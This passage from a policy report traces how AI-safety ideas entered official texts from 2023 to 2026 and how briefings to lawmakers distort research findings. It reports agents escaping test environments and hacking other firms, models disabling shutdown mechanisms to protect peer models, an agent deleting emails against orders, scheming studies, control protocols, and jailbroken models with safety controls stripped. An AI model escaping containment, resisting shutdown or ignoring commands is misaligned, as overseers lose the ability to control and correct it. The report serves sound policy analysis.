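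Researchers from a centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security gave a very different demonstration on 22 April. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes a closed session, which any House member could attend, on AI models without their usual safety guardrails. The researchers, who concealed the models' names, showed that these models would help plan violent attacks when an ordinary model refused. Members could question the models themselves, and Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, said one had answered a request for help with a serious crime in under three seconds.

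August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called what he had seen "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails. Another Republican, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, said Congress was "light years behind". The members did not need a list of famous signatories to be concerned, which fits García Martínez's joke that a robot doing a backflip teaches people more about what is coming than any polished pitch. But a fast and alarming answer may be wrong, and a legislator cannot learn from watching a model produce it how much it would help a criminal who already had a search engine.

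The two demonstrations also led people to different conclusions. The aide wanted agencies to have more access to powerful models after seeing one find flaws that defenders could fix, while members wanted more guardrails after seeing models help with attacks. Both sessions were about what people might do with AI, and neither showed a system escaping its makers' control. Advocates who hope that concern about familiar dangers will lead officials to take loss of control seriously can point to the strong reactions in April, but Soares would say that the members were reacting to a different problem.

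Concern about loss of control reached the same committee a few months later, after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. In August, Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez, who led its cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Sam Altman requesting a briefing. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), they wanted to know how the models had got around the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. The lawmakers chose these questions themselves but still depended on OpenAI to answer them.

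A lawmaker who wants to avoid that can call outside experts instead. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on 16 September for senators of both parties about the dangers of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists his guests as Hinton, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Max Tegmark, who heads the institute behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The list included no AI company and no one known for doubting that AI could cause extinction.

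## Which of the ideas appear in official texts, and how did their meaning change?

On 23 September 2026, a week after that briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Six days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for all AI. Sanders used the word roughly as Bostrom had, while Trump wanted to replace "artificial", which he dislikes. Counting uses of the word in government documents would therefore overstate the forums' influence, because the count would include Trump's order.

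### How to trace an idea

Shared wording does not prove that one text came from another, since two writers can choose the same ordinary term or take it from a third writer. Political scientists reconstruct decisions with a method called process tracing, which sorts evidence by how much it can prove. In a "hoop test", an explanation fails unless a certain fact holds. For an idea to have influenced an official text, it must be older than the text, and the drafters must have had some way of hearing about it. Many false explanations also pass that test. A "smoking gun", such as a footnote or a drafter's public acknowledgement, nearly proves the link. But officials seldom write footnotes, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against a link.

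The links between the forums' ideas and official texts fall into three grades:

- Documented: a citation, a known drafter or an acknowledgement connects the text with the earlier source.
- Likely: an unusual phrase, an exact number or a distinctive design matches, or the same adviser worked with both sides.
- Weak: the two share only a common word, or several other sources would explain the text equally well.

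On 18 October 2023 Thomas Larsen, then the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, sent a comment to the federal government's National AI Advisory Committee. Larsen (2023) referred its members to a post on the AI Alignment Forum for an overview of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. He also asked for a registry of advanced chips that would record their location and owners. Twelve days later President Biden signed an order that required companies to report the location and total power of large computing clusters. Larsen's comment almost certainly came too late to explain the close resemblance between this requirement and his proposal, because an order that runs to dozens of pages takes months to prepare. The comment shows little more than that forum material was reaching federal advisers.

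### Extinction and loss of control

In 1951 Turing imagined machines taking control, but the version of this idea that spread through the forums owes more to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, which defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In May 2023 the CAIS statement narrowed this to "the risk of extinction from AI".

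Five months later, the governments that met at Bletchley Park did not mention extinction in their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It listed deliberate misuse alongside loss of control, and added privacy, bias and disinformation. It did not define "catastrophic", so a delegation could sign with nothing worse than a large cyberattack in mind. It also did not specify whose intent an AI system should follow, which may have made it easier for the United States and China to accept the same wording.

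The link is likely because few people outside alignment research and the AI companies used "alignment" in this sense, and because Christiano and Bengio both advised the British taskforce and reviewed the discussion paper for the summit. But no public draft shows who chose the phrase, and every government that signed could have changed it.

The declaration is not legally binding, but EU legislators reused its language. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats the phrase about control and alignment word for word and attributes the concern to "international approaches". Recitals explain a law but impose no duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, matters more to companies, which can choose to sign it and then use it to show that they are meeting binding duties under the Act. The code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability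 to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts both behaviours. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter, so this link is documented.

Biden's order had already put the idea in a more military context. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave three examples of dangerous abilities in its definition of a risky model: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but the order treated it as a threat to national security and public safety and did not mention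 extinction.

By 2026, "loss of control" could mean a single incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act that July, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a security test and compromised the start-up Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Officials could then order the company to shut the model down.

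That remedy works only if somebody can still turn the system off, which the forum writers feared would be impossible. The bill therefore deals with a milder and more frequent problem, which makes it easier to enforce because an official can establish whether a model broke into a company's servers. Its sponsors would answer that a government learns to prevent large failures by stopping small ones. Soares would probably reply that a procedure for small failures gives false comfort about the large one. The bill had not become law by late 2026.

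### Compute thresholds

A training run consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and its compute is the total number. Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total like this:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

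Regulators use the amount of compute that goes into training a model as a proxy for its abilities. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that language models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as developers increased compute, data and model size. Since then, larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A company also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model to test. Because the largest runs are so expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Russell had told the Senate that nobody could yet write a rule banning only the systems that posed an existential risk. A compute threshold avoids this difficulty by selecting models for closer scrutiny rather than banning them.

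Training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and a trained model can improve if it gets more time to work on each answer. A small specialised model may also be dangerous, so Biden's order set a second threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Larsen told the advisory committee that training compute was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest models would cross the threshold in a little over a year. The drafters expected this. They defined the models that worried them by ability, and used 10^26 only until the Commerce Department worked out something better. For clusters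 they set a separate threshold of 10^20 operations per second, a theoretical speed at which a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

This idea came only partly from the forums. In his magazine essay of March 2023, Yudkowsky told governments to "put a ceiling on how much computing power anyone is allowed to use", and to lower it over time. But OpenAI researchers had been charting the growth of training compute since 2018. In July 2023 a group from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, published a paper on regulating "frontier AI". It discussed compute as a practical first test of which models to cover. RAND also acknowledged giving the White House recommendations for some of the order's provisions. The institutes and companies therefore probably influenced the order, while its link to the forums is weak.

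Yudkowsky wanted a limit that nobody could exceed. Under Biden's order, a company that exceeded 10^26 operations had to report to the government and could then continue. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He later called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

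The compute threshold in Biden's order reappeared in California law after the order was revoked. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order used the same phrase and number, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. California's legislators also counted the compute used in later fine-tuning, and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A young company that has rented a lot of chips but has hardly any customers is therefore exempt from those duties.

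The EU chose a threshold ten times lower than the American one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Since August 2025, developers of models in this category have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. EU negotiators agreed the figure about five weeks after Biden signed his order, so they probably had the American approach in mind, but they set the threshold low enough to include GPT-4.

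SB 53 remains vulnerable to federal action. Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but in November 2026 ethanelasky still listed a bill that would override such laws among the proposals before Congress.

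### Tests and "if-then" promises

ARC Evals based its work on checking whether a particular model can copy itself to another computer, which people can agree to do even if they disagree about whether AI will ever escape control. It called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". In September 2023 it proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first of them that month, crediting ARC Evals with originating the approach.

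Such a policy works in four steps:

1. The company names an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.
2. It tests its new models for signs of that ability.
3. If a model has it, the company must put certain protections in place, such as tighter security for the model weights.
4. If the company cannot do so in time, it delays the model's release or stops developing it.

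Karnofsky later called these "if-then commitments". In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, he gave the formula: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place."

The formula reached governments quickly. At a summit in South Korea in May 2024, leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). Separately, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind before they signed, so the link between those policies and the promise is documented. Ministers at the summit also warned about "autonomous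 replication and adaptation", a term from ARC Evals.

The Seoul commitments have no legal force, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Larsen had objected to this arrangement before the summit, citing Anthropic's policy as an example of a voluntary standard. He argued that some companies would never adopt one, and that the financial incentive to continue would weaken the standards of those that did. He wanted a regulator that could refuse a licence.

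California took a middle course. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and then to follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators noted in their findings that leading developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the link between the companies' frameworks and the law is documented here too. Legislators added whistleblower protections and a duty to report serious incidents, but left out the promise to stop. A company can comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it, though journalists and rivals can at least read it.

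SB 53 also narrows the danger to something a court can assess. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Bostrom was concerned with all of humanity, but officials can enforce the California law without deciding whether extinction is plausible.

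The federal government has kept the tests but not the promises attached to them. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. It is in effect, but companies can decline to take part. Sunak had obtained a similar voluntary promise of access in 2023.

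### Alignment, interpretability and control research

Alignment researchers have also wanted governments to fund scientific research, including work on interpretability and control. Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Control research develops safeguards that work even if the model is trying to get around them. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, set out this approach in December 2023 and tested safeguards meant to be "robust to intentional subversion". In one set-up, a weaker but trusted model checks code written by a stronger, untrusted model and sends the most suspicious pieces to a person. The method assumes that developers may have failed to align the stronger model, so they do not have to solve alignment before using it.

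The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It called for a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and said that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood".

The heading did not mention alignment, and the plan gave a different reason for the research, which was that the armed forces cannot rely on a system if nobody can predict what it will do. The order that commissioned the plan (Federal Register, 2025) had made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A general might fund the same experiment as an alignment researcher, but to deploy the system sooner rather than to learn whether anyone should deploy it.

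The link is likely for "control", because the word was new as the name of a research field and Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, had followed the safety debate closely as a writer before he joined the White House. The link is weak for interpretability, which has many other possible sources, including DARPA's programme on "explainable AI", which was under way by 2017. The plan is a statement of policy that agencies carry out under their existing powers. The White House summarised it a year later in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and mentioned the removal of "onerous regulations" but not the research.

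Hawley and Blumenthal went further with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers above a compute threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gave the purpose as collecting data on "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". The department would also suggest possible rules for artificial superintelligence, MacKenzie writes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

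The bill also defines "scheming behavior", a term with a precise meaning in alignment research. The word is unusual enough in legislation that it probably came from that field. A 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In the bill, as reproduced on congress.wiki, scheming is behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators". The senators' definition doesn't require the model to be seeking power. That makes the term easier to apply, because testers can catch a model lying but can seldom prove that it lied to gain power. It also makes the term broader, so that it covers a model that lies about having finished a boring task.

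*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a review by a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, found only "a handful of small issues" with the bill and welcomed it as a foundation for later controls. The review shows that the bill suits people with the researcher's views, but it was written weeks after the senators introduced the bill and is no evidence that MIRI helped to draft it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

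### Superintelligence

In a 1998 essay, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In his 2014 book, he described it as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that only equalled people at everything would not meet either definition.

Sanders's office has left unusually clear evidence of what it read. In March 2026 it drafted a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The draft (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. It also quotes a 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by Hinton and Bengio, that demanded "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Six months later Sanders proposed such a prohibition, so this link is documented. The 2025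 statement would have allowed the ban to end once there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development was safe, whereas the ban Sanders and Casar proposed was permanent.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also sets a lower threshold for superintelligence. It covers a system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range" of fields. Much of that wording had already appeared in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of superintelligence, and "cognitive performance" had appeared in Bostrom's book. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" became "match or exceed", and his "virtually all domains" became "a broad range". A machine that only equalled people would now count, although most writers would call that artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already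 qualify.

When the sponsors unveiled the full bill, news reports gave a stricter test. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" and did not mention matching it. Developers would need to know which test applied, because the penalties run up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors added a second definition based on danger. It covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The forum writers had worried about humanity in general, but an advocate following Wasil's advice to argue from American interests would also have added the U.S. government. The bill would also ban systems with what Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics",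 including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Testers have caught existing models deceiving people, so the ban, read literally, might cover systems well short of superintelligence. Casar insisted that the bill would not pause all AI. The bill has no legal force, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

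The White House's use of "superintelligence" has a separate history. At a summit in July 2025, on the day the administration released its AI Action Plan, Trump asked for a new name for AI because he could not stand anything artificial, but he did not propose one, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that he would use "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as Roll Call quotes him. A week later he signed the order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). AI companies had used the word for years and could have picked it up from Bostrom, but nothing connects the order with his argument.

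*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence, which is borrowed from the existing legal definition of AI. It covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, so a program that recommends films counts as Super Intelligence. The order leaves out Bostrom's condition that the machine must outperform people, along with any suggestion of danger. It presents the technology as a source of "limitless opportunities".

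The order binds executive agencies but changes no law. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to existing statutes. If Congress adopted a definition that covered all AI, it would be hard to write a ban on superintelligence without explaining that the ban used the word in a different sense.

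Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found both terms on the same government web pages, and half of the 12 research projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or nearly reached, "the high bar of super intelligence", which is close to Bostrom's meaning.

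The table sets out the main links and the legal position in early December 2026.

| Idea and earlier source | Official text | Link | What changed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control (Bostrom, 2002) | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Likely | Extinction dropped, misuse and social harms added | None |
| Loss of control (Bostrom, 2014) | EU code of practice, 2025 | Documented | Became a risk for companies to assess and reduce | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with binding duties |
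| Loss of control (forum writers) | AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Likely | A permanent loss became a single incident | Not law |
| Compute limits (Yudkowsky, institutes and companies, 2018–2023) | Biden's order, 2023 | Weak from forums, likely from institutes and companies | A falling ceiling became a duty to report | Revoked January 2025 |
| Compute threshold (Biden's order) | EU AI Act, 2024 | Likely | Lowered to 10^25, presumption open to challenge | In force |
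| Compute threshold (Biden's order) | California's SB 53, 2025 | Likely | Same 10^26, revenue test added | In force |
| If-then commitments (ARC Evals and Anthropic, 2023) | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Documented | Little, companies still set their own thresholds | Voluntary |
| If-then commitments (company frameworks) | California's SB 53, 2025 | Documented | Publication compulsory, promise to stop dropped | In force |
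| Control and interpretability (Redwood Research and many others) | AI Action Plan, 2025 | Likely for control, weak for interpretability | Alignment dropped, military reliability added | Policy, not law |
| Scheming (Carlsmith, 2023) | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Likely | Motive dropped, any deception of operators counts | Not law |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998 and 2014, and the 2025 statement) | Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Documented | Bar lowered, danger test added, ban made permanent | Not law |
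| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998 and 2014) | White House order, 2026 | Weak | Covers all AI | Binds federal agencies' wording only |

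## How do briefings mislead officials, and what can prevent it?

A research finding usually passes through several people before it reaches a lawmaker. Researchers boil a long paper down to an abstract, a journalist or campaigner takes one sentence from it, an advocate repeats that sentence in a meeting, and a staffer puts it in a memo. All of them may be honest, and the lawmaker can still end up believing something the researchers never found. Claims about AI tend to change in six ways:

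- Someone drops a caveat, or turns "could" into "will".
- Someone borrows authority by crediting a claim to a more impressive source than the real one.
- A listener takes a technical word in its everyday sense.
- A listener takes an analogy literally and applies it where it no longer holds.
- A speaker retells a test result, or even a thought experiment, as an event.
- A speaker cites only the findings that support one side.

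### Technical words and everyday meanings

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words such as "hallucination", "reasoning", "agent" and "alignment", which have a narrow technical definition and a much richer ordinary meaning. In everyday speech, an agent can deliberate and bear responsibility, but an AI agent is typically a program that repeatedly generates text, reads the result and calls other software until it meets a stopping condition. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but developers usually measure something narrower, such as how well a model's answers match people's recorded preferences. A minister who learns that a model is "aligned" may wrongly believe that engineers have given a moral assurance about it.

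The three authors coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a redefined term to evoke its familiar meaning while being able to fall back on the technical one. A speaker can do this without meaning to deceive, if the misunderstanding was foreseeable and the speaker's institution gains from it. The authors think scare quotes and footnotes do little good, and want researchers to use plainer terms. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, made a similar complaint in the 1970s. He suggested that a programmer who had named a routine UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone could be convinced that it understood anything.

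This is a philosophical argument, and LaCroix and colleagues did not test how officials understand the words. They also claim that both utopian and catastrophic talk about AI ultimately serves to generate hype and accumulate capital, which is hard to reconcile with Hinton's resignation from Google. A staffer would learn nothing from a briefing about G0034, so defining the familiar word is often more practical. Hawley and Blumenthal defined "scheming" in their bill, so a reader can see what it covers. But a definition helps only if listeners know which one applies, and since the White House renamed all AI "Super Intelligence", a federal official and a campaigner may mean entirely different things by that term.

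### Three claims in a leaflet

In April 2026 Alon Torres, a volunteer, prepared *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026), a four-page leaflet to leave with congressional offices after meetings. It gives the CAIS statement on extinction accurately and quotes word for word a passage in which Anthropic calls the industry's lack of safety mechanisms alarming. But three of its most striking claims differ from the research they are based on.

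The first is about biological weapons. Torres lists as a recent milestone that AI "crosses the threshold for meaningfully helping produce known biological weapons", even for users without specialist training. He gives no source beside the claim, but elsewhere in the leaflet he relies on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. The company wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold. Its tests were consistent with the model giving specific, useful help and saving even experts a lot of time, so it applied strong safeguards. With those in place, it rated the risk of catastrophe in this category as "very low but not negligible".

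Torres therefore presented an unresolved question as settled, and left out Anthropic's overall conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low. A sceptical official might discount that conclusion because Anthropic was assessing its own product, but would need to know about it to make that judgement.

The second claim is that a study of more than 180,000 transcripts found "698 incidents of deception in the wild", a fivefold increase in six months. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for posts on X in which people shared screenshots or links showing AI systems misbehaving. They narrowed the posts down in stages:

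| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched keywords | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that an AI model flagged as possible reports | 183,420 |
| Posts that a second model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want, but they counted "scheming-related" incidents, which need not be covert. In one alarming case, an agent openly deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means that scheming or something like it is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report has credibility problems. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

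The data do show an increase, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, though over five months rather than six. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so more talk about scheming does not fully explain the rise. But more people were also using AI agents, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that people may have become better at noticing and documenting scheming.

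Some of the confusion started with the researchers. In their abstract they call all 183,420 items "transcripts", although elsewhere they describe them as reports that may or may not be credible. In one chart title they call the 698 "misalignment incidents". A campaigner who read only the abstract and the chart would have missed most of these distinctions.

Third, Torres writes that, according to a 17,000-person study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and tests by the evaluation group METR, "the rate of AI improvement" is doubling about every four months. That would mean that progress itself gets twice as fast three times a year. But the doubling is in the length of the tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need.

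The study had 17,000 evaluations, not 17,000 people. According to MIT, workers judged AI output on more than 3,000 tasks, which the leaflet calls "job categories". Torres also says AI "will" complete most text-based work tasks with 80–95% success by 2029. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying it "could" do so "at a minimally sufficient quality level".

The team has since published a larger version. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations of more than 6,000 tasks. Workers with experience of each task scored the output from 1 to 9, where 7 meant it was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits. Across all models, the output reached that level 60% of the time, matched an average worker's 50% of the time and beat it 27% of the time.

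The mathematics shows why "doubling" sounds more dramatic than it is. The researchers fitted this curve to their data:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task duration)

Doubling a task's duration adds 0.30 to its logarithm, which lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by 0.08. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, this is a drop of only about two percentage points. Success rates rose by about eight to ten points a year, so newer models gained those two points in under three months. The researchers put the doubling time at 2.7 months. The doubling time and the yearly gain describe the same progress, but a lawmaker who hears "doubling every few months" will probably imagine something much faster than nine points a year.

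Mertens and colleagues still call the pace rapid. They now project 88–97% success by 2030 at the minimal standard, but treat this as an upper bound because it assumes recent trends continue. Their main finding is that AI improves gradually across many kinds of work instead of suddenly taking over a few, which they think leaves governments time to prepare. Torres mentions that the improvement is broad but omits their view that governments have time to prepare.

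Torres could have corrected all three claims and still had a worrying leaflet, and opponents would have found it much harder to dismiss. It would have said that Anthropic could not be confident its model was below the weapons threshold, that users had posted hundreds of credible reports of AI systems defying or misleading people, and that AI already did usable work on most of a very large sample of text-based tasks.

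### Smaller changes in the same leaflet

The leaflet also contains other kinds of distortion. Torres introduces a list of incidents as behaviour that AI systems developed "without being instructed or trained to act this way". The first is an early version of Mythos breaking out of a secured computer. But the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage from Anthropic's report showing that a simulated user had told the model to try to escape and to send the researcher a message. The model then did further things, which Torres is right to call unrequested. The difference matters to a legislator because in July an OpenAI agent really did escape a test and compromise another company.

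Torres credits *Science*, a leading scientific journal, with a study of AI models that protected each other from being shut down. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a major AI conference, lists the paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. An official would need to check whether *Science* published the research or only reported on it. Torres describes the findings correctly. The researchers told the models only about past dealings with another model and never told them to protect it, yet some models disabled shutdown mechanisms or tried to copy the other model's weights.

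The leaflet also has an analogy that officials could easily take too far: "AI chips are to AI models as uranium is to nuclear weapons." Both are scarce inputs that come from a few suppliers, so governments can try to track them. But every bomb needs its own uranium, whereas anyone with a trained model can copy it for almost nothing and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, so inspectors who counted every chip in a data centre could still miss a stolen copy.

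In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, the web page that accompanies the leaflet, Torres (2026) offers a card of advice that he says is drawn from "140+ congressional briefings". He made the materials partly with resources from ControlAI, whose adviser García Martínez had counted 140 introductory briefings, all with British lawmakers or their staff. These are almost certainly the same meetings. The mistake may be innocent, but an American volunteer would reasonably trust the advice more if it came from briefings to Congress than from briefings to British lawmakers.

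### A drone that killed nobody

People with much more authority have made worse mistakes. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's write-up, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

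News outlets around the world picked up the story in early June, days after the CAIS statement on extinction. The Air Force denied that it had run such a simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

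The story is a version of the forums' classic argument that a machine with a fixed goal will treat anyone who can stop it as an obstacle. It explains the argument well as a thought experiment. But when people retold it as a test that had actually happened, it seemed to be the evidence the argument then lacked, and few people would suspect its source, a serving officer, of exaggerating.

### The "black box" claim

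Opponents of regulation have misled officials too. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. Advocates of safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes", because nobody can follow how they reach their answers. The firm told the committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". In November its founders repeated the claim in an open letter to President Biden.

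Nobody had resolved the issue. The best-known advance that autumn came from Anthropic, whose researchers identified thousands of understandable features in a model with a single layer. The model was experimental and tiny compared with the commercial systems the committee was asking about. Almost two years later, the Trump administration, which did not favor AI regulation, still described the inner workings of the most advanced systems as poorly understood.

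The firm was defending open-source models, which anyone can download and examine, and it may have confused seeing a model's numbers with understanding them. The downloaded file contains billions of numbers and no explanation of them. The firm had also invested heavily in AI companies that could have lost money under new rules. If the Lords had believed the firm, they would have had much less reason to ask for independent testing.

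### Chatbots and biological weapons

At the first of Schumer's closed Insight Forums, in September 2023, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told senators about Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. According to the *Washington Post*, he said his team had removed its safety controls with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then produced instructions for making a biological weapon. In other accounts, the weapon was anthrax. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that people could already find such information online.

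Harris was right that removing the controls was cheap. The following month, a separate group of researchers removed them from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But he didn't tell the senators whether the model would help a person more than a search engine would. Zuckerberg's reply was also incomplete, because public information can still be hard for a novice to find, judge and put together, and a good chatbot might help with that. Settling the matter required a test that gave one group a chatbot and a similar group only the internet, then compared the results.

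Most early research did not compare people who used chatbots with people who did not. In a June 2023 paper that advocates cited widely, MIT researchers described how students with no scientific training had questioned chatbots about pandemics for an hour. No group tried the same exercise without a chatbot, so the paper could show that chatbots discussed the subject, but not that they made an attack any easier.

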